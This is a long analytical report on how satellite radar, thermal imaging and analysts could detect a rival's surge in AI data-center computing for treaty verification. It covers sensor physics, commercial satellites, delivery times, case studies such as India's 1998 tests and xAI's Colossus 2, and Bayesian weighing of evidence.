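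A rival could also jam the radar deliberately. Miranda and colleagues report that software has cut the share of Sentinel-1 data contaminated by radio interference from 20% to below 1%, but persistent jamming still contaminates some data and is increasing in sensitive areas. Jamming a radar satellite over a data center would normally seem strange, so it might attract more attention than the equipment it was meant to hide.

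### A test with hidden military vehicles

Detection and false-alarm figures for industrial sites are scarce. The port study leaves checks against independent records of port activity to future work. In one of the clearest military tests, researchers in Sweden placed vehicles in a pine forest in four arrangements and imaged each arrangement on six passes of an airborne radar. *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* (2022) analyzed the resulting 24 images, each covering 6 square kilometers.

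The researchers sorted the images by flight direction into three stacks of eight. Each stack had two images of each vehicle arrangement, so a spot where a vehicle was parked in one arrangement was normally empty in the other six images. The median brightness at each point therefore gave a picture of the forest without vehicles, and software looked for differences between this picture and each image. The software found 97% of the vehicles, with 0.11 false alarms per square kilometer.

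Even at that rate, an analyst watching a campus of 3 square kilometers, like the one in Abilene, would have to check one false alarm in every three images, or about 14 over six weeks of daily images. A satellite would probably do worse. The Swedish radar used wavelengths of several meters, which pass through leaves and produce almost no speckle. The vehicles also stood among trees, where metal is easier to pick out than it would be among the existing metal at a data center.

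## Measuring heat with thermal sensors

A data center gives off more heat when its computing load rises, and thermal sensors can detect warm surfaces from orbit. They may therefore reveal that a finished data center's load has risen since the previous week, which radar and ordinary cameras can't reliably detect. However, a heavier load may warm the site's surfaces by only a few degrees, and sometimes not at all.

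### How radiation becomes a temperature

A warmer surface gives off more infrared radiation at every wavelength. A thermal sensor measures radiance, which is the power a surface sends in one direction, per square meter and per micrometer of wavelength. The operator calibrates the sensor against something of known temperature, often a heated plate inside the instrument. Software then turns radiance into temperature with Planck's law, which describes an ideal emitter:

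*temperature = 14,388 ÷ (wavelength × ln(1 + 119,100,000 ÷ (wavelength⁵ × radiance)))*

The wavelength is in micrometers and the temperature in kelvins. At 10 micrometers, a radiance of 9.9 watts per square meter, per steradian (the unit of solid angle) and per micrometer corresponds to a temperature of 300 kelvins, or 27 °C. One more degree would raise the radiance by about 1.6%.

A real surface emits only a fraction of the thermal radiation that an ideal one would at the same temperature, and that fraction is its emissivity. Paint and asphalt usually have an emissivity above 0.9, but that of shiny bare metal may be below 0.2. The metal mostly reflects the cold sky, so an unpainted duct can look much colder than it is. If the software uses 0.95 for a roof whose true emissivity is 0.90, the reading can be up to about 3 °C too low. The software also has to correct for water vapor, which absorbs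 some of the radiation on its way up and adds some of its own.

Zhan, Bechtel and colleagues (2025), in *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard*, put the resulting errors over cities at 3 to 5 °C or more. Errors that large can hide a change of a few degrees, but they matter less when an analyst compares two images of the same site. A roof's emissivity is much the same from week to week, so most of that error cancels out. Errors from the viewing angle cancel out only if the angle stays the same, because a tilted view takes in more walls and fewer roofs.

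A bigger problem is that air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these sensors use. An air-cooled chiller releases its heat as warm air, but the sensor barely detects that air and mainly detects the fan blades, coils and casings it has warmed. If the tops of 200 chillers cover 5,800 square meters and each warms by 3.8 °C, they radiate only about 0.13 megawatts more. That is less than 0.3% of the 50-megawatt rise in the earlier example, so an analyst has to infer nearly all of the extra heat from the temperature of a few surfaces.

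### Mid-wave and long-wave sensors

A surface at 300 kelvins emits about 14 times as much radiation at 10 micrometers, in the long-wave band, as at 4 micrometers, in the mid-wave band. But each extra degree raises the mid-wave signal by about 4%, compared with 1.6% for the long-wave signal. The mid-wave band is especially good for detecting very hot objects. Metal at 700 kelvins is about 950 times as bright as metal at 300 kelvins when measured at 4 micrometers, but only about 18 times as bright at 10.

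Mid-wave images can also be sharper. To separate details 3.5 meters apart from an altitude of 500 kilometers, a telescope needs a mirror about 0.7 meters wide at a wavelength of 4 micrometers, but 1.7 meters wide at 10 micrometers. The difference in mirror size matters a lot to a company that wants to launch small, cheap satellites.

Mid-wave sensors have the drawback of also picking up reflected sunlight. At 4 micrometers, a roof that reflects a fifth of the midday sun sends up roughly as much reflected sunlight as heat radiation, so a shiny roof can look warm in a daytime image. At 10 micrometers the reflected sunlight is negligible, although the sun still warms the roof.

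Both kinds of sensor work in the dark, since surfaces radiate all night, but not through cloud. Cloud droplets absorb the radiation from the ground and emit their own, so the sensor measures the temperature of the cloud instead. SatVu markets its thermal images to data center investors with a promise of oversight "regardless of weather", but Zhan and colleagues say that surface temperatures are completely unavailable under cloud. When it launched its newest working satellite, SatVu (2026) also said that its images could show through smoke which units of a burning refinery were still running. This claim is more believable, because most smoke particles are much smaller than the wavelength of thermal infrared radiation.

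Thin cloud can be worse than thick cloud, because an analyst may not notice it. If a high, thin cloud at −23 °C blocks a tenth of the radiation from ground at 27 °C, a sensor working at 10 micrometers will read almost 4 °C too low. That error could hide the entire effect of a heavier load.

### Why a large pixel hides a small source

A thermal pixel averages the radiation from everything inside it. For modest temperature differences, the result is roughly:

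*pixel temperature = background temperature + (share of pixel that is warm × extra warmth)*

Suppose a row of chillers is 2.5 meters wide and 40 meters long, and its top is 10 °C warmer than the roof around it. In an image with 3.5-meter pixels, if the row fits within one line of pixels, it covers 71% of each pixel along its length, and those pixels read about 7 °C warmer than the roof. If the row is centered on the boundary between two lines, the pixels on both sides read about 3.6 °C warmer. Either way, the row should stand out on a clear night.

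A 100-meter pixel covers 10,000 square meters, and the row fills 1% of it, so the pixel warms by only 0.1 °C. A good sensor can measure that difference in principle. But if the next image is shifted by 5 meters, 5% of the pixel changes from, say, roof to grass. If the grass is 5 °C cooler than the roof, the shift alone changes the reading by 0.25 °C.

A change in load produces an even smaller signal. In the earlier example with fixed-speed fans, the exhaust warms by 3.8 °C. If the top of the row warms by the same amount, the best-placed 3.5-meter pixels warm by 2.7 °C and the 100-meter pixel by 0.04 °C.

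Dilution is less severe when a 100-meter pixel contains many chillers. If the 200 chillers are spread evenly over 10 hectares of roofs and yards, they cover about 6% of the area and raise its average temperature by 0.22 °C. That rise is still far too small to detect reliably when weather changes the temperature of the whole scene by several degrees.

This dilution affects very hot objects much less in mid-wave images. One square meter of metal at 700 kelvins (427 °C), such as the top of a turbine's exhaust, would make a 3.5-meter mid-wave pixel read almost 200 °C. The same metal would raise the reading of a 100-meter long-wave pixel by about 0.1 °C.

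### The thermal satellites

SatVu, a British company, sells the sharpest commercial thermal images, which come from its HotSat satellites. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* describes a planned constellation of mid-wave infrared satellites. The main public alternatives are Landsat and ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station since 2018.

| | Band | Pixel size | Smallest difference the sensor can register | Revisit interval |
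|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotSat-2 | mid-wave | 3.5 m | unclear | 2–3 days by day, and the same by night |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | long-wave | 100 m | about 0.05 °C | 8 days with both satellites |
| ECOSTRESS | long-wave | about 70 m | 0.1–0.2 °C | 1–5 days, at varying hours |

The HotSat-2 revisit interval is an estimate for a site at 40 degrees north, based on the same orbital geometry used for ordinary cameras. The sensitivity figures cover only noise inside the instrument, not errors from emissivity, the atmosphere or the viewing angle, which are usually much larger. Landsat passes over in mid-morning, when the sun is already warming the roofs, and takes night images only on request.

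HotSat-2 has a better schedule. WMO's *Satellite* record lists it in a 512-kilometer orbit that crosses the equator northbound at noon, so it crosses southbound around midnight. Midnight is close to ideal for taking a mid-wave image of a roof and noon is about the worst time, so a customer who wants a reliable baseline should mostly order night images.

Relying on one satellite is risky. SatVu launched its first, HotSat-1, in June 2023, and an anomaly ended its service that December, according to ESA's *HotSat-1 Overview*. SatVu had no replacement in orbit until HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that it entered commercial service three months later. A monitoring program built around HotSat-1 would have gone two and a half years without comparable images from SatVu.

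HotSat-3 has now launched too, and WMO's *Space-based Capabilities (OSCAR/Space)* gives the date as October 1, 2026. NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026) records that SpaceX launched a large group of small satellites that day, and HotSat-3 was almost certainly among them. If SatVu takes as long to prepare HotSat-3 as it did HotSat-2, customers could start ordering images around the end of December.

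Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026) describes SatVu's plan to expand to a ten-satellite constellation with up to 20 revisits a day, which the company expects to complete by the end of 2029. At 40 degrees north, however, ten satellites would get roughly 10 to 13 chances a day to image a site, even if they could tilt 45 degrees, and only about half of those would come at night.

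Other companies are mostly designing for different customers. The German company OroraTech looks for wildfires with pixels of about 200 meters, which are too coarse for a single data center. The Indian startup SatLeo Labs wants to provide near-real-time temperatures for tracking urban heat, crop stress and wildfires (Kuthunur, 2026, *India's SatLeo Labs wants to build a 'thermometer for Earth' in space*). Hydrosat, which has mainly served farmers, announced a constellation called Osiris that is supposed to cover wide areas every day (Hydrosat, 2026). Its planned Nyktòs program is more relevant to a government watching a rival, because it is meant to develop high-resolution thermal imaging for government surveillance and reconnaissance (Faleti, 2026, *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs*).

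Governments may secretly have sharper thermal sensors. From an altitude of 400 kilometers, a mirror 2.4 meters wide could in theory separate details 0.8 meters apart at a wavelength of 4 micrometers. That resolution would nearly eliminate dilution for a row of chillers, but weather and fan speed would still affect the readings.

### Does heat show how hard a site is working?

The best-known thermal image of a data center shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to SatVu (2025), the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. SatVu didn't name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that Riot Platforms owns a 700-megawatt mine in Rockdale. The image doesn't come with a measured load.

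SatVu presented the image in December 2025 as an example of seeing activity as it happens, but it was probably taken in 2023, before the satellite failed. A single image also can't show how well the method tracks changes. Riot's mine would be a good place to test that, because Riot shuts down many of its machines when electricity in Texas is expensive. Someone could compare night images from before and during a shutdown with the mine's meter readings.

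SatVu has been careful in some of its claims about data centers. In Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the company's Thomas Cobti said its images can show when air conditioning switches on, when certain substations start to emit heat, and when water cooling is in use. These are all changes from off to on, which an investor waiting for a new building to open wants to know about.

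HotSat-2's first images, released in May 2026, suggest that thermal data can arrive in time to be useful. SatNow's *SatVu Releases First Light Imagery from HotSat-2 Satellite* reports that the satellite detected activity at a Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced that it had resumed making fuel from domestic crude. HotSat-2 also took night images that show the Gorgon natural gas plant in Australia operating, which SatVu offered as evidence of round-the-clock production.

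The image of India's Jamnagar refinery comes closest to measuring how intensely a site is operating. According to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*, SatVu detected reduced operation there during the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. SatVu's technology chief also said that thermal data can confirm "what is running, when, and at what intensity" (isstracker.pl, *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia*, 2026). But the Jamnagar finding doesn't include the size of the reduction, and an analyst could reach it by counting cold furnaces. Refineries are also much easier targets than data centers, because their furnaces and flares are hundreds of degrees hotter than their surroundings.

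Nuclear analysts have used heat in a similar way for years. In 2017 the website 38 North judged from thermal images of Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, that the plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel had operated intermittently. It couldn't determine how much plutonium the plant had produced. In December 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that water flowing from a new reactor at Yongbyon was warm. This was a sign that the reactor had started up, but it didn't show how much power the reactor was producing.

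Reactors like these are also easier to detect than data centers because they release much of their heat as warm water at one outlet. A data center on a lake or river could look similar if its outlet were near the surface, but deep water can hide a great deal of heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that thermal sensors would be unlikely to detect an operating underwater data center drawing 150 to 200 megawatts, except in shallow, calm water.

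The clearest thermal evidence from an AI data center came from an aircraft. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published thermal images of the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Local officials had said only 15 turbines were in use, but the images showed heat from 33 of the 35 on site. The images clearly showed whether each turbine was on, but not how much power it was producing.

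In this case, counting the running turbines could give a rough estimate of power use. The 35 turbines had a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts, or 12 megawatts each, so an extra 50 megawatts would take about four more. HotSat-2 could probably count them at night, since even one square meter of hot exhaust would make a pixel visibly brighter. Counting would be much less reliable at a site that can also draw on the grid, or one that raises the output of turbines already running.

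### The data heat island dispute

A study from 2026 seems at first to offer much broader evidence. Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, started with a database of more than 11,000 data centers and kept those outside dense cities. After removing problematic data, they had 6,733 sites, with satellite temperatures from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-meter grid. For each site, they compared the average surface temperature in a given month with the average over the preceding years:

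*temperature rise = this month's average − average of the previous k months*

With a five-year baseline (*k* = 60), the average rise when a data center started operating was 2.07 °C, and individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. Baselines of one to ten years gave nearly the same average. The researchers also reported an average rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometers from the sites, and estimated that 343 million people lived within 10 kilometers of one.

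Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures*, mentions independent researchers who attribute much of the temperature rise to construction on empty or green land, not to computing. This is plausible because grass and trees cool themselves by evaporating water, while roofs and parking lots don't, so a new warehouse would also make the ground look warmer from space. The study compares each site with its own past, but not with other new buildings of the same size.

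The timing of the warming supports the study. Builders usually clear the land a year or more before a data center opens, so warming caused by construction should begin well before the opening, but the study found a jump when operations began.

But these sites use too little electricity to cause that much warming. A surface that warms by 1 °C radiates about 6 more watts per square meter. Over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometers, that is about 380 megawatts, not counting heat that the wind carries away. The International Energy Agency estimates that all the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. Divided among 11,000 sites, that is about 4 megawatts each. The atmosphere would send some of the radiation back down, but that could hardly explain a nearly hundredfold gap.

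A single building can't easily warm the ground 4.5 kilometers away either, so the measured warming may have another cause, such as wider development around the sites or an artifact of the data processing. Comparing the data centers with warehouses that opened nearby in the same years would help settle this. CP24's *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centres* (2026) reports that Andrea Marinoni, the lead author, acknowledged there are still big gaps in understanding how data centers affect their surroundings. theslop-news.pages.dev's *AI doesn't just consume power* reports that he stands by the findings, but the comment it quotes, a call to design data centers carefully, doesn't answer the objection about buildings.

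Even if the study is right about the cause, it doesn't show that a satellite could detect a dash. Averaging thousands of sites can reveal an effect too small to see at any one of them. If each site's monthly temperature varied by about 2 °C for unrelated reasons, the average of 6,733 independent sites would vary by only 0.02 °C. A government watching one site would still see the full 2 °C variation. A six-week dash would also provide only one or two monthly averages, and a site going from 65% to 90% load changes much less than one starting up.

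### Could a satellite see an extra 50 megawatts?

HotSat-2 could probably detect the change at an air-cooled site with fixed-speed fans, given several clear nights. The best-placed pixels would warm by about 2.7 °C, and averaging hundreds of pixels would remove most of the sensor's own noise. Weather would be harder to correct for, because a warmer night also heats the exhaust. The analyst could remove much of this effect by comparing the chillers with an unheated surface in the same image, such as an empty parking lot. After that correction, differences in wind, humidity and viewing angle might still leave errors of one or two degrees.

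The more realistic rise of 23 megawatts would be much harder to detect. It would warm the exhaust by only 1.8 °C and the best pixels by about 1.3 °C, which is within those errors.

Sunlight makes daytime images much less useful. Zhan and colleagues note that some surfaces can be 20 to 30 °C hotter than the air on a clear day. Ten hectares of roof under a high sun receive about 100 megawatts of sunlight. If a pale roof absorbs 30% of that when clean and 50% when dirty, the dirt adds 20 megawatts of heat. A few months of dust could therefore warm the roof more than a dash would. This heat fades at night, although thick concrete can stay warm for hours after sunset.

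Variable-speed fans could completely hide an increase in load from a thermal sensor, because they can remove the extra heat by moving more air, without making the exhaust any warmer. Even with a perfect temperature reading, an analyst can't determine the load without knowing the airflow.

If the operator instead switches on spare chillers, the change could be obvious. An idle chiller would warm from about air temperature to perhaps 10 °C above it. An analyst could compare the number of warm units with the usual number for similar weather, and might notice 50 extra ones in a single clear night image. SatVu has already shown the same on-or-off evidence at Rockdale.

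Cooling towers give a weaker signal because most of the heat goes into evaporating water. At about 25 °C, warming air that stays saturated with moisture takes roughly four times as much heat as warming dry air. With the same airflow, extra heat that would warm dry exhaust by 3.8 °C would warm a tower's exhaust by only about 0.9 °C. A steam plume can also hide the tower, since its droplets block infrared as a cloud does. The Federation of American Scientists notes that water-cooled chillers are generally indoors, so the towers may be the only part of such a system that a thermal sensor can detect.

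The substation may be a better place to look. Most of the heat from a heavily loaded transformer comes from current in its windings, and this heat grows with the square of the load. Going from 65% to 90% of the transformer's capacity nearly doubles this heat. By a standard engineering formula, with typical values for a large transformer, the oil inside would warm from about 33 °C to about 48 °C above the surrounding air. The casing and radiators would warm somewhat less, but the change would still be several times larger than at the chillers. It also wouldn't depend on how the site cools its chips.

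In practice the signal would often be smaller, because data centers usually have spare transformers that share the load. If each one went from 32.5% to 45% of its capacity, the oil would warm by only 4 or 5 °C. Transformers also have cooling fans, which may switch on as the load rises. A large transformer covers just a few of HotSat-2's pixels, and in China the substation is often indoors. Still, transformers seem promising enough to test at a site whose owner will share its meter readings.

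Landsat and ECOSTRESS would almost certainly miss the 50-megawatt rise. It would warm their pixels by a few tenths of a degree at best, and the weather changes pixel temperatures by much more than that between passes. They could still help, because their years of free records show how the whole area warms and cools with the seasons. HotSat-2 began commercial service only in June 2026, so no customer yet has a full year of its images to use as a baseline.

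## From a collected image to an analyst's judgment

An image from any sensor still has to reach an analyst, who decides whether 50 extra warm chillers indicate a dash or just a week of hot weather. Satellite companies now deliver images very quickly, but the analyst's judgment usually takes longer, and the most serious mistakes happen at that stage.

### From the satellite to the customer

Vantor's *Real-time Geospatial Intelligence* (2026) describes four steps in delivery. The satellite sends its data to an antenna on the ground. A network then carries the data to a central processing site, often hundreds or thousands of miles away. This transfer can take 15 to 30 minutes. There the data waits behind other images from the same fleet before software turns it into a picture. Finally, the supplier puts the picture on a server for the customer. Vantor says these steps typically take 90 minutes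 or more for a customer without its own ground station. If the supplier has few antennas, the satellite may take hours just to reach one.

In early tests, Vantor cut the total to between 11 and 15 minutes by processing the data where it is received and putting urgent images in a separate queue. *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (Werner, 2026, SpaceNews) describes a demonstration at a company meeting in January. An executive announced that a satellite overhead would photograph the venue, and the image was available 13 minutes later. Vantor told SpaceNews that an unnamed customer was receiving images in 11 to 15 minutes. Customers with Vantor's equipment on their own premises can order, receive and process an image in 15 to 20 minutes.

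Among other suppliers, European Space Imaging says it can deliver images within 15 minutes of collection, according to BARSC, a British trade association. BlackSky quotes 60 to 90 minutes. Planet commits to delivering SkySat images within 24 hours, although most arrive far sooner. These are all suppliers' own figures, and they don't always measure the same thing. Vantor points out that some companies count an image as delivered when it reaches a server, before the customer has downloaded it.

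The shortest time comes from the war in Ukraine. In June 2026 InternetUA's *Україна скоротила час ударів по цілях на 90%* (2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that Vantor's images were reaching front-line units in about 15 minutes, down from hours or days. By November the reported time from request to delivery was seven minutes. Lenta.ru's *Получение Украиной от США спутниковых снимков целей в России сократили до семи* (2026) describes this as normal service. NEWSru.co.il's *Украина сможет получать спутниковые снимки ситуации на фронте вдвое быстрее* (2026) reports only that Vantor said it had demonstrated that speed, which seems more likely. Seven minutes is only possible if a satellite is already approaching when the customer asks.

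Getting an image to the ground quickly also requires an antenna in the right place. From a 500-kilometer orbit, a satellite can send data to antennas up to about 2,000 kilometers away. An antenna in Ukraine or Poland can therefore receive an image of the front line during the same pass. To do this for a rival's data center, the watcher needs an antenna in a friendly country within range. Huawei's site at Horinger is about 1,400 kilometers from Seoul, so an antenna in South Korea could receive an image of it almost immediately. If no friendly country is close enough, the satellite has to hold the image until it reaches an antenna or send it through a relay. Satellogic, a satellite company, has tested links between two satellites and says it delivered data within a couple of minutes of capture.

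Cutting delivery time from 90 minutes to 11 saves about 0.1% of a six-week dash. James Mason, Planet's chief space officer, told SpaceNews that the question is how fast delivery needs to be, since cost and complexity rise as delays shrink. Someone watching data centers could reasonably buy the slower service and spend the savings on more images.

### What software now does

The best public evidence on automated screening comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images for the American military and government. Its main tool for recognizing objects, NGA Maven, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because it was collecting far more drone video and satellite images than people could look at.

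In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), then the agency's director, said Maven had 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January of that year. He said the agency was receiving millions of detections a day, so many that it used AI to help sort them. He also said the time its models took to process an image had fallen by 80% in a year, but he didn't give the earlier time.

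These numbers mostly describe battlefield work, such as finding vehicles and choosing targets. The NGA adopted Maven for its own work later. Poulson reports in *The next year of AI target analysis* that in January 2025 an NGA official said significant integration of Maven into the agency's systems had begun only months before. One reason was that the original version ran on a secret network, while most of the agency's work is done on a top-secret one. The official also described a separate automated system called ASPEN, which is meant for warning and so is better suited to monitoring data centers.

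Automation has since gone further. Whitworth said in June 2025 that the agency was circulating some intelligence that no person had touched, labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, the label shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result. But Whitworth said a person may need to check the machine's answer in work involving warning, targeting or the safety of navigation.

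In May 2026 Brett Markham, deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said the aim was to get information to analysts in minutes instead of hours. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that software detects objects and flags anomalies on a large scale, while people concentrate on interpretation. Markham also said that some people believe the agency can know everything all the time, and that he wished this were true. In July the agency was still looking for software to detect changes worldwide, though mainly to keep its basic maps up to date (Vance 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*).

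All this saves less time at a known data center than it would in a search. An image of the Abilene campus at 30-centimeter resolution has about 33 million pixels, enough to fill four ultra-high-definition screens, so an analyst could look over the whole site in a few minutes. An image of China at the same resolution would fill almost 13 million screens.

Software is also harder to train for this job. A model can learn to recognize tanks from thousands of labeled pictures, but nobody has published a similar collection for dashes. It can learn what is normal for a site and flag changes, but that doesn't explain why they happened. Newer AI models might help with this. Whitworth said the agency had begun training leading commercial models on its own past reports, and in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put models from OpenAI, Google and others on classified networks. Such a model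 could probably suggest explanations and draft a report in minutes, but a government would still have to decide how much to trust the answer when the next step might be sabotage.

### What people still decide

The analyst first checks whether the apparent change is real by ruling out snow, shadows, thin cloud and misalignment between the two images. The analyst then compares the site with its own baseline, checking how many chillers usually run on similar nights and whether the same thing happened the previous autumn, and looks for a permit or press release that explains the change.

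A second analyst should then try to prove the first one wrong. This works best if the second analyst examines the image before hearing the first one's conclusion, because it's hard to recognize a generator after a colleague has identified it as a chiller. The report should state the finding, how confident the analysts are in it, and which innocent explanations remain.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
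| Downlink | minutes, or hours if no antenna is near | Vantor |
| Transfer, processing and delivery | 11–15 minutes at best, including downlink; usually 90 minutes or more | Vantor |
| Automated screening | minutes | NGA's stated aim |
| First reading | 10–30 minutes | estimate |
| Comparison with the baseline | 1–3 hours | estimate |
| Second opinion | 2–24 hours | estimate |
| Report | 2–24 hours | estimate |

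The last four steps seem to have no published measurements, so the table gives estimates for analysts who know the site and are on duty. The delay is much longer when no analyst is on duty. When a satellite photographs a Chinese data center at 10:30 on a winter morning, it is 9:30 the previous evening in Washington. A Washington office without a night shift would open the image almost 12 hours later. An image taken on Saturday morning in China, which is Friday evening in Washington, would go unopened for about 60 hours, until Monday morning.

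### India's nuclear tests, 1998

The best-known case of images read too late also involved a site analysts already knew. In late 1995, American intelligence saw India preparing for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The United States protested, and many observers credit the protest with stopping the test. But on May 11, 1998, India set off nuclear explosions there, and American intelligence had given no warning.

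*U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) explains that the 1995 protest may have shown India what American satellites could detect. The planners told only a few senior people and worked hard to avoid preparations that satellites would easily see. The trade publication Geospatial World reports that Indian scientists knew the satellites' schedule, and that images from the weeks before the tests seemed to show routine maintenance. CBS News also reports that imagery specialists first told officials, soon after the tests, that recent activity had looked routine.

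Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reports that the first clear signs of India's coming nuclear tests emerged late on Sunday night, Washington time, when none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert. The tests took place shortly after six the next morning. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, also concludes that satellite images could have provided early warning but nobody analyzed them in time.

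Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, found that the United States was collecting more images than it could read. He said this left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor." Best adds that it was easier to justify expensive collection systems than the analysts to use them. The gap should be smaller now that software can screen every image, but a flagged image can still go unread overnight.

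Hiring more analysts wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because the analysts also didn't expect a test. India's new governing party had publicly promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons," but Indian officials assured American visitors that they would do nothing hasty. According to Best, analysts persistently tend to dismiss actions that seem irrational to them. Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts and people who would argue for the unpopular explanation. A data center watch could do the same by asking one analyst to make the strongest honest case that a dash has begun.

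### Colossus 2 and the wrong kind of cooler

A more recent case shows that analysts can judge a data center's capacity well when they use the right limit, in this case cooling. On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's newer Memphis site, Colossus 2, was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later Epoch AI disputed this. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), the site had about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run its reported 550,000 Nvidia chips at full power even in winter.

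The company's figures later supported the objection. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes a stock-market filing that gives roughly 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 chips. At that rate, 550,000 chips would need about 1,050 megawatts, three times the cooling that Epoch AI found in January. The same page dates a satellite image to January 13. If Epoch AI based its reply on that image, the judgment came six days after collection. This is a rare public example with both dates, though it comes from a small research group that wasn't treating the question as an emergency.

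Epoch AI put the site's computing power at 239 megawatts in January, 490 in April and 946 in June. Epoch AI uses a peak factor of 1.4, so a whole site reaches one gigawatt when its computing reaches about 714 megawatts. A straight line between the April and June figures crosses that level around May 10, so Musk's announcement was nearly four months early. Epoch AI had earlier forecast the milestone for February, but by January it expected May, which was about right.

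The later figures depend on the filing. It gives cumulative totals of about 210, 430 and 830 megawatts for the servers. Multiplied by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual allowance for other computing equipment, these match the later figures of 239, 490 and 946 to the nearest megawatt. Epoch AI used the images to test whether the filing was believable. It calculated that by June there was enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of computing and enough generation for about 900.

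Other people's equipment counts are more useful. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 chillers on August 22, 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 on September 8. Both put the total cooling capacity at about 200 megawatts. The data company Cleanview counted about 59 gas turbines, with a combined capacity of roughly 1.3 gigawatts, in images from mid-May 2026. The site had no grid power, so those turbines limited how much it could draw. Cooling and generating capacity are useful upper limits on a site's power use because it can't run for long beyond either.

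Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site. A perfect fan count doesn't help an analyst who has misidentified the equipment, because different types remove very different amounts of heat. By Epoch AI's figures, each fan on the Omaha cooling towers removes about 15 megawatts of heat, while each chiller at Colossus 2, with all its fans, removes only about 1.7 megawatts.

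Epoch AI could tell that the result, 1.5 gigawatts, was far too high for the building. But a check like this only catches large errors, and a mistake that inflated the answer by 30% might have gone unnoticed. A frightened government might also be less willing to question a high number that confirmed its fears. The safest precaution is to have a second analyst identify the equipment before anyone calculates megawatts.

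### How much one sign should change the odds

Suppose the analysts have identified everything correctly, and the site really is giving off tens of megawatts more heat than usual. They still have to judge how likely a dash is. Bayes' rule gives the answer if they can estimate three numbers:

*probability after seeing the sign = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × o)*

Here *p* is the probability of a dash estimated before anyone saw the sign, *d* is the chance that a dash would produce the sign, and *o* is the chance that the sign would appear in an ordinary period of the same length.

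Suppose an analyst starts with a 2% probability that a dash is under way at one large site during a six-week period. A dash might produce a visible rise in heat only half the time, since the developer may just reassign chips that were already busy. An ordinary six weeks might produce one a quarter of the time, because of a popular product or a hall coming back from maintenance. A visible rise would then increase the probability from 2% to only 3.9%, and no rise would lower it to 1.3%.

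| Sign | Chance during a dash | Chance in an ordinary six weeks | Probability of a dash after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trucks than usual | 40% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Tens of megawatts more heat | 50% | 25% | 3.9% |
| Fifty unplanned chillers within two weeks | 10% | 0.2% | 51% |

All of these percentages are assumptions, and nobody has good data for them, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values. The heat is five times as likely as the chillers to accompany a dash, but it is far weaker evidence because it is also common without one. The chillers are strong evidence of a dash, but their absence is almost no evidence against one, because nine dashes in ten wouldn't need them.

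The starting probability matters just as much. If a spy has already reported that the developer is planning a dash, and the government reasonably puts the chance at 20%, the same rise in heat raises that to 33%. In 1998 the analysts' starting probability for an Indian test was probably too low, so ambiguous images couldn't have changed their minds.

Combining several signs is difficult because a second sign can confirm the first without helping to explain it. If a second sensor shows that the transformers are also warmer, the analyst can be more confident that the load has risen, mostly because the first sensor is less likely to be wrong. But demand for a popular product would warm the transformers too, so the second reading does little to show whether the cause is a dash or ordinary business.

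Evidence from outside the site can help more. Suppose the developer suddenly limits how much its customers can use its models, and this happens in 20% of dashes but only 2% of ordinary periods. If the two signs were independent, the probability of a dash would rise from 3.9% to 29%. They probably aren't, because a very popular product would both raise the load and force the company to ration its service. The analyst needs evidence that distinguishes a dash from a popular product, such as whether the company's sales or published usage figures are also rising.

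### False alarms over many sites

A government watching 50 sites with PlanetScope images alone would get about one false alarm a week at a 1% error rate. If it used every kind of sensor and got a usable reading of each site daily, the same error rate would produce about 21 false alarms in six weeks and 180 in a year. If the errors were independent, about 17 of the 50 sites would have at least one false alarm in a six-week period.

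Analysts could easily handle 21 alarms over six weeks, which would take about ten hours at half an hour each. Passing too many of them on to decision-makers would be a problem, because an official who has heard several false warnings may not pay much attention to the next one.

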